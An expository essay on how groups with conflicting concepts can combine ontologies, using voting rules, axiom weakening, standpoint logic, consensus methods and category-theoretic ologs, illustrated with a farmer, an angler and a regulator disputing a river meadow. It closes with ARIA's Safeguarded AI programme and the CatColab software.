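Each party's view is consistent. The farmer can infer that the site is farmland, the angler that it isn't wetland, and the regulator that some wetland isn't farmland. But two of the three parties accept that all wetland is farmland, two accept that the site is wetland, and two accept that it isn't farmland. An ontology containing all three majority statements contradicts itself. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program using this ontology could prove any false statement about the site.

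The majority rule is safe if every contradiction on the agenda comes down to at most two statements. If more than half of the parties accept one statement and more than half accept another, at least one party accepts both. Since no party's own view is contradictory, the two statements must be compatible. This reasoning fails for three statements, as the meadow shows. Requiring more than two-thirds of the parties to accept each statement would fix it, because fewer than a third would then leave out any one of the three, and at least one party would accept them all. But with only three parties, "more than two-thirds" means everyone, and the collective ontology is empty.

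### Why no simple rule works

Porello and Endriss list properties that a group might want its aggregator to have:

- Anonymity: every party counts equally.
- Neutrality: if two statements have the same supporters, the aggregator accepts both or neither.
- Independence: whether the aggregator accepts a statement depends only on who supports that statement.
- Groundedness: every statement in the collective ontology comes from at least one party.
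- Exhaustiveness: the aggregator leaves out a submitted statement only if adding it would cause a contradiction.
- Semantic unanimity: whatever follows from every party's ontology also follows from the collective one.

Exhaustiveness suits the open-world assumption because it would keep the regulator's statement about nitrate. Semantic unanimity is very hard to satisfy, although it sounds modest. Suppose everyone agrees that "marsh", "fen" and "mire" mean the same thing. The farmer submits "this site is a marsh", the angler "this site is a fen" and the regulator "this site is a mire". All three can infer that the site is a marsh, but each statement has only one supporter, so the majority rule accepts none of them.

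An aggregator that is anonymous, neutral and independent can use only the number of supporters a statement has. To preserve the agreement about the marsh, it must therefore accept every statement with one supporter. Porello and Endriss extend this argument to any number of supporters. They prove that only two aggregators have all three properties and semantic unanimity: the union rule, and the rule that accepts everything on the agenda, including statements that nobody submitted. Both produce a contradiction in the meadow case.

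If the group instead requires consistency, it can accept only the statements that every party submitted, and in this case there are none. This result assumes that the aggregator is also anonymous, satisfies slightly weaker versions of neutrality and independence, and includes any submitted statement that follows from the ones it has accepted.

Independence is the easiest property to give up, because when statements conflict, support for one can reasonably count against another. Porello and Endriss describe a procedure that takes statements in order of support and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The result is always consistent and exhaustive. But the three statements about the meadow have two supporters each, so someone has to decide their order, and the one placed last is rejected.

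Another procedure looks for the consistent ontology that makes the parties lose the fewest statements in total. It doesn't count the statements they gain, since a party may not mind a statement on which it has no view. Whichever two of the three statements the group keeps, one party loses nothing and the other two lose one each, so this procedure also produces a tie.

The group can also vote in two stages. If it votes first on the facts about the site, it decides that the site is wetland and not farmland, so it has to drop "every wetland is farmland". The result is the regulator's view. If the group votes first on how the concepts are related, it keeps "every wetland is farmland" and has to drop one of the facts, which gives either the farmer's view or the angler's. Porello and Endriss regard all these procedures as building blocks, too simple for real use. A more sophisticated procedure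 would still need a way to break the tie, because the parties' positions are symmetrical.

### Weakening a statement instead of dropping it

In *Repairing Socially Aggregated Ontologies Using Axiom Weakening*, Porello, Troquard and colleagues propose rewriting one of the conflicting statements so that it claims less. The statement "every C is D" gets weaker if we replace C with a narrower concept or D with a broader one. For example, "every wetland is farmland" can become "every drained wetland is farmland", which is compatible with the other two statements. The group can then infer that the meadow is not a drained wetland.

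It could also weaken one of the other statements:

| Old statement | Weaker statement | What now follows | Who keeps both original statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wetland is farmland | Every drained wetland is farmland | The site is not drained wetland | Regulator |
| This site is wetland | This site is low-lying land | The site is not wetland | Angler |
| This site is not farmland | This site is not ploughed farmland | The site is farmland | Farmer |

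Each repair gives one party everything it submitted, even though it looks like a compromise. Under the first repair, the farmer and the angler keep part of a statement they would otherwise have lost completely. If three of the valley's ten wetlands are drained, the farmer can still infer that those three are farmland, but can no longer infer anything about the other seven. The repair also gives up groundedness, because nobody submitted the new statement.

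A program can make the first repair only if it has a reference ontology that classes drained wetlands as a kind of wetland. Without suitable background knowledge, the program can only replace the statement with one that excludes nothing, such as "every wetland is something", which amounts to deleting the original. The choice of reference ontology therefore affects which compromises the group can consider.

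In *Two Approaches to Ontology Aggregation Based on Axiom Weakening*, Porello, Troquard and colleagues derive the reference ontology from the parties' priorities. Each party ranks every statement on the agenda. The program looks for a consistent set of statements that includes as many of the parties' first choices as possible, then breaks ties by comparing second choices, and so on. This gives the parties some control, but somebody still has to put the statements on the agenda, such as one about drained wetlands.

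Porello and colleagues also compared two ways of using these repairs. In one, simulated parties vote and the program then weakens statements until the result is consistent. In the other, the parties take turns adding their favourite remaining statement, in a weaker form if necessary. They tested both on seven ontologies from BioPortal, a collection of biomedical ontologies, after making each one inconsistent in 250 ways.

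A party's satisfaction was the share of its own statements, and of the relations between classes that follow from them, that the collective ontology preserved. Turn-taking averaged 0.92 across the seven ontologies and voting 0.90. A stricter measure also penalised statements in the collective ontology that the party hadn't accepted. Voting did better on this measure, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.68 for turn-taking. This makes sense, because a majority can keep a statement out by voting but can't stop another party from adding it on its turn. With one exception, both methods did significantly better than deleting random statements or keeping only unanimous ones.

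But the simulated parties had random preferences, and the scores are based only on what follows logically. We can't tell from them whether the farmer would accept "every drained wetland is farmland" as a fair version of the original view or see it as a defeat.

### Standpoint logic

A group doesn't always need a single answer. Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph, in *Standpoint Logic* (2021), propose keeping conflicting views in one system by labelling each statement with the standpoint it belongs to. If s is a standpoint and φ is a statement, the main expressions are:

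- □_s φ: according to s, φ is unequivocally true.
- ◇_s φ: according to s, φ is true in at least one acceptable sense.
- t ⪯ s: t *sharpens* s, meaning that t inherits everything s is committed to and may add more.

The symbol * stands for the universal standpoint, which covers all the others. Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph interpret these expressions using *precisifications*, which are ways of making every word completely precise. Each standpoint s is a non-empty set of precisifications. The formula □_s φ holds if φ is true in every precisification in s, and ◇_s φ holds if φ is true in at least one. If the regulator hasn't decided whether land that floods once in ten years counts as wetland, such land is wetland in some of the regulator's precisifications and not in others.

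The disagreement about the meadow becomes:

- □_farmer[every wetland is farmland] and □_farmer[this site is wetland]
- □_angler[every wetland is farmland] and □_angler[this site is not farmland]
- □_regulator[this site is wetland] and □_regulator[this site is not farmland]

These six statements are consistent because no single precisification has to satisfy all three views. A program can infer □_farmer[this site is farmland] without having to attribute that conclusion to anyone else. It can also infer both ◇_*[this site is wetland] and ◇_*[this site is not wetland], so the group as a whole has no definite answer about whether the site is wetland.

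The program can also find agreement that nobody had noticed. In this case, all three parties are committed to "if this site is farmland, then it is wetland". The vote could not have revealed this, because the statement wasn't on the agenda. The agreement is weak, though. The farmer accepts both halves, but the other two are committed to the statement only because they deny that the site is farmland, and in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

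*How to Agree to Disagree* (Gómez Álvarez, Rudolph and Strass, 2022) describes two sources that define a forest differently. One defines it by land cover, as an ecosystem with at least 20% tree canopy and at least half a hectare of land. The other defines it by land use, as a connected area that people use as forest, so a temporarily cleared plot is still a forest. Both sources also accept a general ontology in which nothing is both land and an ecosystem.

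Someone who merges the two definitions might drop that last statement to avoid a contradiction. The result is consistent but absurd. A parcel of land that counts as a forest by its use must now also satisfy the other definition, so it becomes an ecosystem that has another parcel of land. They could instead create two concepts, "forest by cover" and "forest by use", but then broadleaf forest, tropical forest and every other kind of forest would also need two versions.

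Standpoint logic lets us draw joint conclusions from the sources without changing their definitions. In the example, a certain city has a forest under both definitions, though one defines a forest as an ecosystem and the other as the land under it. That agreement is enough for many purposes, such as listing cities with forests.

Checking consistency in the simplest version of standpoint logic is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than in ordinary propositional logic. *Automated reasoning support for Standpoint-OWL 2* (Emmrich, Gómez Álvarez and Strass, 2023) extends standpoint logic to OWL 2, the standard language for writing ontologies, using a translation that lets existing programs do the reasoning. *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025) and *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (2026) add conclusions that new information can overturn.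 The 2025 paper applies this to medical bodies that define polycystic ovary syndrome by different symptoms.

The parties still have to share quite a lot. In the 2022 version, all standpoints concern the same set of objects, and a name refers to the same object in every standpoint. The farmer and the regulator can disagree about what kind of place the meadow is, but "this site" must refer to the same land for both. If the regulator draws the boundary around the whole floodplain and the farmer draws it around one field, someone has to resolve that difference first.

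Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph designed the logic for differences in how people use words, not in what they believe about the facts. One person may call an apple red and another may call it yellow without either being wrong. But if the angler denies that the meadow is wetland because he has only visited it in August, a visit in January would be more useful than a separate standpoint. Treating every disagreement as a difference in standpoint could leave factual mistakes uncorrected.

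For a similar reason, the logic can't represent one party's misunderstanding of another. "According to the regulator, the farmer holds that φ" reduces to "the farmer holds that φ". So if the regulator misreads an alarm from the AI monitoring system, the logic can't record that misreading as the regulator's view of the system's standpoint. Standpoints also don't determine what to do. If the farmer applies to plough the meadow, the regulator still has to say yes or no.

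### Creating agreement

Voting and standpoint logic both start from views the parties already hold, but people building an ontology often don't have definite views until they start to discuss it. Neuhaus and Hastings (2022) argue in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation* that most of the work is creating agreement that didn't exist before. Textbooks tend to describe the job as collecting expert knowledge and writing it down in logic, and newcomers are surprised by how long it takes.

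Their example is the biological cell, a basic concept in a mature science. One dictionary requires a cell to have a nucleus, which would exclude bacteria. The Common Anatomy Reference Ontology defines a cell as an anatomical structure with a connected compartment inside a plasma membrane. The Cell Ontology uses similar wording, but explicitly includes cells that are no longer part of the organism they came from, such as those in a laboratory dish. One of the two authors helped write the anatomy definition, which took a group of experts several hours of intense discussion. Some of them considered the result an unsatisfactory compromise.

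Neuhaus and Hastings recommend several techniques for such discussions. The ontologist (the specialist who helps the experts build the ontology) can ask them to explain their work to an outsider, and can draw a diagram while they talk. Experts are more willing to correct the ontologist's diagram than a colleague's. If people use a word in different ways, the ontologist can ban it temporarily and give each possible meaning an empty label such as x1 or x2. The experts first agree on which of these meanings the ontology needs, then choose names for them.

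This could have helped with the meadow. Suppose x1 is land that floods every winter and x2 is land that stays waterlogged all year. The regulator may have meant x1 by "wetland" and the angler x2, so both could be right about the site. The vote treated "this site is wetland" as one statement because Porello and Endriss assume that the parties share a vocabulary. A group that votes before checking that assumption may get a contradiction from people who don't disagree, or a consistent result that each of them understands differently.

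Agreement among the developers isn't enough, because an ontology for a whole field also has to suit people who didn't help develop it. Neuhaus and Hastings advise against including "all swans are white", which may work for birds in Europe but makes the ontology useless in Australia. They suggest "all mute swans are white". This is the same kind of change as axiom weakening, except that people make it in advance, for users they haven't met.

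They also doubt that computers can take over the work. Experts' writings disagree, so a program can't extract a single ontology from them, and the methods of the time couldn't resolve the differences. That objection is weaker now that language models can propose definitions and revise them after failures. Their other argument doesn't depend on how good the program is. People would not accept even a perfect computer prediction of an election in place of a vote, because they want to be heard. Similarly, experts are more likely to use a definition they dislike if they took part in the discussion. This seems right for a land register, whose users can ignore or fight its definitions. It matters less for an ontology inside one company's software, where management can require people to use it.

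### Cooperating without a shared picture

People can reach consensus in this sense while understanding the subject differently. In *What is an Ontology?*, Neuhaus (2018) considers a manufacturer that builds an ontology of its mobile phones. The designers know little about assembly, and the people in charge of recycling know little about what each part does. The finished ontology contains more than any one of them knows, so it can't describe a single understanding they all share.

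Neuhaus instead proposes that every statement in the ontology must be true according to at least one developer's understanding and false according to none. The developers can contradict each other, as long as no statement in the ontology settles the points in dispute.

None of the three original statements about the meadow passes this test, because each party's view implies that one of them is false. "Every drained wetland is farmland" passes because it follows from what the farmer and the angler believe, and nothing the regulator submitted contradicts it. The test supports this weaker statement but gives no reason to combine it with the regulator's two statements about the site. A cautious ontology would include the statement about drained wetlands and omit any about the meadow. That is a reasonable basis for cooperation unless the group met because of the meadow.

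### Whether discussion makes people structure an issue alike

Some political scientists hope that discussion can help people agree on how to describe a choice, even if they still want different things. Suppose the three parties have to choose a low, medium or high release of water from the dam in July:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Low | Medium | High |
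| Regulator | Medium | High | Low |
| Angler | High | Low | Medium |

Different majorities prefer low to medium, medium to high, and high to low, so every option loses to another. The angler puts medium last because he thinks it would take water from the farmer without saving the trout. If he changed his mind and ranked the options high, medium, low, then medium would beat both alternatives.

The three rankings would then be *single-peaked*, meaning that we can put the options on one line, here from low to high, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle, and with an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle wins. The political theorist Christian List uses the term *meta-agreement* for agreement on the dimension that structures a choice, rather than on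 what to choose.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe how discussion might produce single-peaked preferences. People first settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and pollution among energy sources. They then place the options on it in the same order, with coal at the cheap, dirty end, wind at the clean, expensive end, and gas in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it.

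List and colleagues tested this with data from deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and the researchers interview them again. List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the river example, this share rises from two-thirds to 100% when the angler changes his mind.

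The share increased after deliberation. The increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention, perhaps because people had already thought about the prominent ones, and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally move closer to agreement on what to do, so such agreement can't explain the increase.

This is good evidence that discussion can make people's rankings fit together better, but weaker evidence that people come to share concepts. List and colleagues note that participants might have copied the rankings of politicians they identify with, whose views already fit on a line. The effect was stronger among people who learned more, which counts against this explanation, though those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

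Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement demands much more than it seems to. People must choose the same dimension, order the options along it in the same way, and judge them by it. Ottonelli and Porello argue that this may be harder to achieve than agreement on what to do, and that it leaves little room for people with different values. Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, use computer simulations to argue that the usual account of how deliberation prevents cycles needs qualifying.

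The angler's ranking shows why the first objection matters. He may have been right that trout need a minimum flow to spawn and that a medium release falls short of it. If the discussion teaches him to see the choice as simply less water or more, the cycle disappears, but the group loses the concept of a minimum flow. The group could instead keep his concept and look for a release that just meets the minimum. That would improve its list of options, even if the rankings no longer fitted on a line.

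### Who sets the agenda

Someone has to choose the statements or options before a vote, and that choice can decide the result. In the example of "marsh", "fen" and "mire", all three parties agreed about the site, but the result did not reflect this because the agenda offered three ways to express it. Under the majority rule, whoever writes the agenda can defeat a popular statement by listing it in several equivalent forms. They could also prevent the contradiction about the meadow by listing "every drained wetland is farmland", if they already knew that drainage mattered.

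Different rules exclude different people's concepts. The majority rule drops what only a specialist knows, like the nitrate threshold. Neuhaus and Hastings aim for unanimity and usually advise leaving out a definition if the experts can't agree on it. This protects minorities from definitions they reject, but it also lets a single party keep out a concept that others need. If the farmer refuses every definition of "wetland", the regulator can't use the common ontology to protect wetlands.

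The person who runs the discussion also has influence. Neuhaus and Hastings don't want the ontologist to be a neutral referee, because experts need help to write definitions that are clear and consistent with each other. But an ontologist who rephrases every proposal can easily favour the ones that are simplest to formalise. Their recommendations offer some protection: include people from every group of users, record the reasons for decisions, and make it easy for outsiders to ask for changes. *Deliberative Distortions?* finds that the design of a discussion affects whether participants' views become more uniform or more extreme, and whether some people dominate, so such details are worth getting right. <br>

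Most of these methods would handle the AI monitoring system's seventh number badly. If the parties can vote only on statements in their shared vocabulary, no statement about the number can be put to a vote. If they label it x7 and let the system submit "the river is unhealthy when x7 is high", only the system would support the statement, and it would lose. An exhaustive procedure would keep the statement if it contradicted nothing else, and standpoint logic could keep it marked as the system's own view. In both cases, the regulator would have a record of the concept but still couldn't apply it without asking the system.

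## Mathematical languages for linking models built on different concepts

Merging by vote requires an agreed list of statements, and standpoint logic requires names that refer to the same things for everyone. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, lets the parties start with separate vocabularies. It treats each ontology as an object and each translation as an arrow from one object to another.

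An arrow from one ontology to another must preserve structure. Suppose the angler's ontology relates every pool to the length of river it belongs to. A translation into the regulator's ontology must send pools and lengths of river each to a concept there, and the relation between them to a relation between those concepts. Arrows must also combine, so that translating from the angler's ontology to the regulator's, and then to the farmer's, gives an arrow from the angler's to the farmer's. Every ontology also needs an arrow to itself that changes nothing. With arrows that meet these conditions, we can define merging in the same way for ontologies on any subject.

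### Two small ologs

*Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) describes diagrams called ologs, short for "ontology logs". Each box stands for a type of thing, and each labelled arrow, called an aspect, is a function that takes each thing in the first box to exactly one thing in the second. "A person has a mother" is a valid aspect, but "a person has a child" isn't, because some people have no children and others have several.

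The regulator's olog might have four types and four aspects:

- a water sample *was taken at* a station
- a station *stands on* a reach
- a water sample *describes* a reach
- a reach *has* a legal class

A reach is a length of river to which the regulator gives a single legal class. The regulator also declares a fact, which in an olog means that two paths always lead to the same place. Here, the path from a sample to its station and then to the station's reach leads to the same reach as the direct path from the sample.

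The angler's olog has three types and two aspects:

- a trout *was caught in* a pool
- a pool *is part of* a beat

A beat is a length of river that an angler rents for fishing.

Both parties can fill their ologs with data. Each box gets a list of examples and each arrow a two-column table, so an olog also works as a database design. If the regulator records that sample 12 came from the bridge station, that the station is on reach 3, and that sample 12 describes reach 4, a program can report that the data contradict the declared fact.

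### Merging them as a pushout

The two parties now look for common ground, which is itself an olog. In this case it has one type, "a stretch of river", and no aspects. One translation sends it to the regulator's "reach" and another sends it to the angler's "beat". To merge the ologs, we put them side by side and then treat any two items as one if they translate the same item in the common ground:

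| | Types | Aspects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's olog | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Angler's olog | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Both side by side | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| After joining "reach" and "beat" | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The merged olog contains a path that neither party had before:

a trout → a pool → a stretch of river → a legal class

The angler can now look up the legal class of the water where a particular trout was caught.

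Mathematicians call this construction a pushout. It equates only what the links require and adds nothing else. More exactly, if both parties can translate their ologs into some other olog in a way that treats the common ground consistently, then exactly one translation from the pushout into that olog agrees with theirs. An olog that also equated pools with stations would still treat the common ground consistently, but it would contain an assumption that neither party had made.

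Merging can also produce new conclusions. Suppose the common ground includes three aspects of a stretch of river: who owns it, who operates its sluice and who pays for fish kills. The regulator declares that the owner always operates the sluice, and the angler declares that whoever operates the sluice pays. The merged olog then implies that the owner pays, which neither party could have inferred alone. Spivak and Kent show how to send such conclusions back to each party in its own vocabulary, so the parties can keep their separate ologs.

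Three or more parties may have more than one common ground. The farmer, the angler and the regulator could have one for each pair and one for all three. Counting each party's own olog, that makes seven ologs, linked by nine translations.

### When the link is wrong

The link between "reach" and "beat" is doubtful. Suppose one beat runs past a sewage works, and the regulator classes the water above the works as good and the water below it as poor. The merged olog gives every stretch one legal class, so there is no correct way to enter this beat. The parties should keep the two types separate. They can add a type for overlapping pairs of a beat and a reach, with an arrow to each. This removes the path from a trout to a legal class, which is correct because the beat doesn't determine the class. If every pool lies within a single reach, the angler can restore the path by adding an arrow from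 pools to reaches. Somebody has to think of that arrow, because a pushout only joins existing types and arrows.

A program can reject some bad links by checking their structure. If someone tried to translate "a trout was caught in a pool" by mapping trout to legal classes and pools to reaches, the translation would need a path from legal classes to reaches. The regulator's only arrow between the two runs from reaches to legal classes, so the check fails.

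Suppose someone translates trout as water samples, pools as stations and beats as reaches. Every arrow has a counterpart, because in both ologs something comes from a place that belongs to a length of river. This translation passes the check, but a merger based on it would make every trout a water sample. Spivak and Kent therefore also define a *meaningful* translation. If the first author counts something as an example of a type, the second author must accept it as an example of that type's translation. The regulator would not accept a trout as a water sample, but a program can't detect this from the arrows.

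A wrong link won't cause a contradiction like the one about the wet meadow either. In a basic olog, we can satisfy any set of facts by putting the same list in every box and having every arrow leave its items unchanged. A mistake can therefore spread without warning. If the regulator uses "operates the sluice" to mean turning the handle and the angler uses it to mean deciding when the sluice opens, the conclusion that the owner pays doesn't follow, but the system would still send it to both of them as a derived fact.

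A faulty link is easier to detect when merging the ologs combines two types that one of them keeps separate. Suppose the farmer distinguishes days of high water from days of flooding. The farmer and the angler link "high water" to the angler's "spate", the angler and the regulator link "spate" to "exceptional flow", and the regulator and the farmer link "exceptional flow" to "flooding". Each link may look reasonable, but merging all three ologs makes the farmer's "high water" and "flooding" the same type. A program can report this, but not which link to change.

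The parties might also decide not to merge. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh reports a 2021 talk in which the mathematician David Jaz Myers described "local realism", the view that the world has many non-equivalent models and that each theory must include a way of handling disagreement between them. The mathematics comes from sheaf theory, which studies when separate local accounts fit together into a single one.

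### Testing translations on examples

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's theory of information flow, from 1997, makes examples part of the definition of a translation. They begin with a *classification*, which consists of some things (instances), some types, and a record of which instances belong to which types. A translation from one classification to another, called an *infomorphism*, is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g sends each type in the first classification to a type in the second, and f sends each instance in the second back to an instance in the first. For every instance a and type α, they must satisfy this condition:

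f(a) is of type α if and only if a is of type g(α).

Suppose the regulator classifies daily readings by whether oxygen is low, and the angler classifies visits by whether the trout are gasping at the surface. Let g translate "low oxygen" as "gasping trout", and let f send each visit to that day's reading:

| Angler's visit | Was oxygen low that day? | Were the trout gasping? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes |
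| Tuesday | No | No |
| Wednesday | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday | No | Yes |

The condition fails on Thursday, perhaps because the trout had a gill disease, so this is not an infomorphism. The definition allows no exceptions, whereas the agents in ANEMONE tolerated some. The definition also requires someone to say which reading goes with which visit.

In *The Information Flow Foundation for Conceptual Knowledge Organization* (2018), Kent applies the theory to communities that share a general ontology. The general ontology has types and rules, such as "no water is both clear and cloudy", but no instances of its own. Each community extends it with its own types, rules and instances. To combine the communities' ontologies, Kent first collects all their types and pairs every instance from one community with every instance from the other. Kent then keeps only the pairs whose instances agree on the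 general types, and joins types that the general ontology links.

Suppose the regulator has two samples of clear water and one of cloudy water, the angler has made one visit when the water was clear and two when it was cloudy, and "clear" and "cloudy" are the only general types. Four of the nine possible pairs of a sample and a visit agree. But a pair may combine Monday's clear sample with Saturday's clear visit, because the general ontology does not distinguish days. Adding dates would remove such pairs. The communities can connect their observations only as precisely as their shared vocabulary allows, and with no shared types, every sample would match every visit.

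Kent's method also requires each community's instances to obey its own rules, so communities must first set aside any that don't. This keeps the combined ontology consistent with its data, but it can hide useful evidence. For example, if the angler has a rule that trout always die in water with low oxygen, the day they survived would be set aside, even though it is the one the angler most needs to discuss with the regulator.

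### Parties that use different logics

A basic olog can state that two paths agree, but it cannot state that no wetland is farmland, which is easy to state in a description logic. Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall's institution theory covers cases where the parties use different logics. It describes a logic by its vocabularies, sentences, the situations those sentences can describe, and a rule for which sentences are true in which situations. Translating a sentence into another vocabulary must not change whether it is true of a situation, once we describe that situation in the matching vocabulary. Ologs meet this requirement, as Spivak and Kent explain, and so do many other logics. Mathematicians can then define translations between whole logics, and might move the angler's olog and the regulator's description logic into a richer logic that can express both. This would not settle whether the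 regulator's "wetland" means the same as the angler's "marsh".

### From the mathematics to usable software

Stakeholders often need a model of how a system behaves as well as a list of what it contains. Myers and colleagues work on double categorical systems theory, which uses two kinds of arrow. Roughly, one kind connects systems to form larger ones, and the other translates or simplifies a system. Suppose two models predict the hourly flow of two tributaries. We could connect them and then simplify the result to daily flow, or simplify each model first and then connect them. Modellers can use the theory to state when both orders give the same answer.

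The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The project's aim, quoted in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), is to help stakeholders, domain experts and "computer aides" design a model together. The model would describe an autonomous AI system's environment in a form that people can inspect.

The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, is building software called CatColab for this kind of collaboration. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, users first choose a logic, such as one for database designs or biochemical networks. They then build a model in a shared notebook and can analyze it, for example by running simulations or searching for feedback loops.

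Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced a way to use one model as part of another. In its example, a small model has two variables, prey and predator. More prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to fewer prey. A user imports this model twice, once for rabbits eating grass and once for foxes eating rabbits. The user then assigns "rabbit" to the predator in the first copy and the prey in the second, which joins the copies much as the pushout joined "reach" and "beat". If the user reversed the roles in the first copy, the model would have grass eating rabbits and still be equally well-formed.

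According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), the June release lets users combine models by sharing variables in every logic that CatColab offers, which at first worked only for some logics. Users can also see a diagram of how the parts fit together and return to earlier versions. A link to more advanced simulation software is still a proof of concept. In its overview, Topos also promises tools for translating between models and for combining models written in different logics, but the June release combines only models in the same logic.

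Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* describes an experiment with database designs, using airline journey records in three tables for whole tickets, single directions of travel and individual flights. A language model first writes a simple olog-like design and imports the data. A separate program then checks that every flight belongs to a direction of travel and every direction to a ticket. The user can add the fact that the ticket linked directly to a flight is the same as the ticket linked to its direction of travel, and the program checks this too.

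Language models were good at suggesting further rules, and many of their suggestions, though not all, fitted the data. The user can also ask for a new concept. Each table repeated the city, state and country of every airport, so the user told the language model to make "airport" a separate type. The essay argues that people should work with strict rules that they can easily change. Letting a language model propose changes seems sensible, because a wrong proposal doesn't damage the data. But a rule can fit all the existing records by coincidence, so someone still has to decide whether it should apply to new ones.

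### A change of plan

The programme that pays for much of this work changed direction in late 2025 and again in 2026. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' work against mathematical models of the world. The *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning for this. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

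In 2026, Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The contracts for the mathematical tools did not change. Ammann's new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, runs to the end of 2027. It puts less weight on international agreement about gatekeepers, which now looks less likely, and more on making society resilient.

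The new plan gives more money to the tools and keeps research on helping stakeholders state their goals and on combining their preferences. But the programme will mainly demonstrate the tools on secure software, where the parties probably disagree less about concepts than the users of a river do. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about whether people with different concepts, such as a farmer, an angler and a regulator, can build a model together.

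Even some sympathetic mathematicians are cautious. Baez, whose work influenced the project, writes in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that he has no idea how successful it will be. Matteo Capucci, who takes part in the programme, replies there that much of the work combines existing methods, and that the innovation is mostly in combining them all at once.

### Who supplies the concepts and the links

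Ammann's plan requires a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language in which people can express and combine many kinds of model. The parties would no longer need to share concepts such as "reach" or "beat", but they would need to express their own in this language. That may suit the regulator, who already has a database. But the angler may recognize a good pool without being able to say what makes it good, and no one can add that knowledge to an olog until he, or someone helping him, can describe it.

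Finding out what people mean can take a lot of work before any mathematics starts. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the medicines industry for its work on supply chain models. Programs that search for correspondences can suggest links between the resulting models, and language models can suggest new types. But a link from trout to water samples would pass the structural checks, so people also have to compare examples.

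The same is true of the river's AI monitoring system. Its olog could have an aspect that takes each day to the system's seventh number, while the regulator's has one that takes each day to a nitrate level. If they link only the days, the regulator can look up both numbers for a given day without knowing what the seventh number measures. They could also link the two aspects, because both take a day to a number. The merged olog would then require the two numbers to be equal every day, and the data would soon show that they aren't. That would expose the mistake but wouldn't supply a better link, and no better link exists if the regulator has no concept that matches the seventh number.
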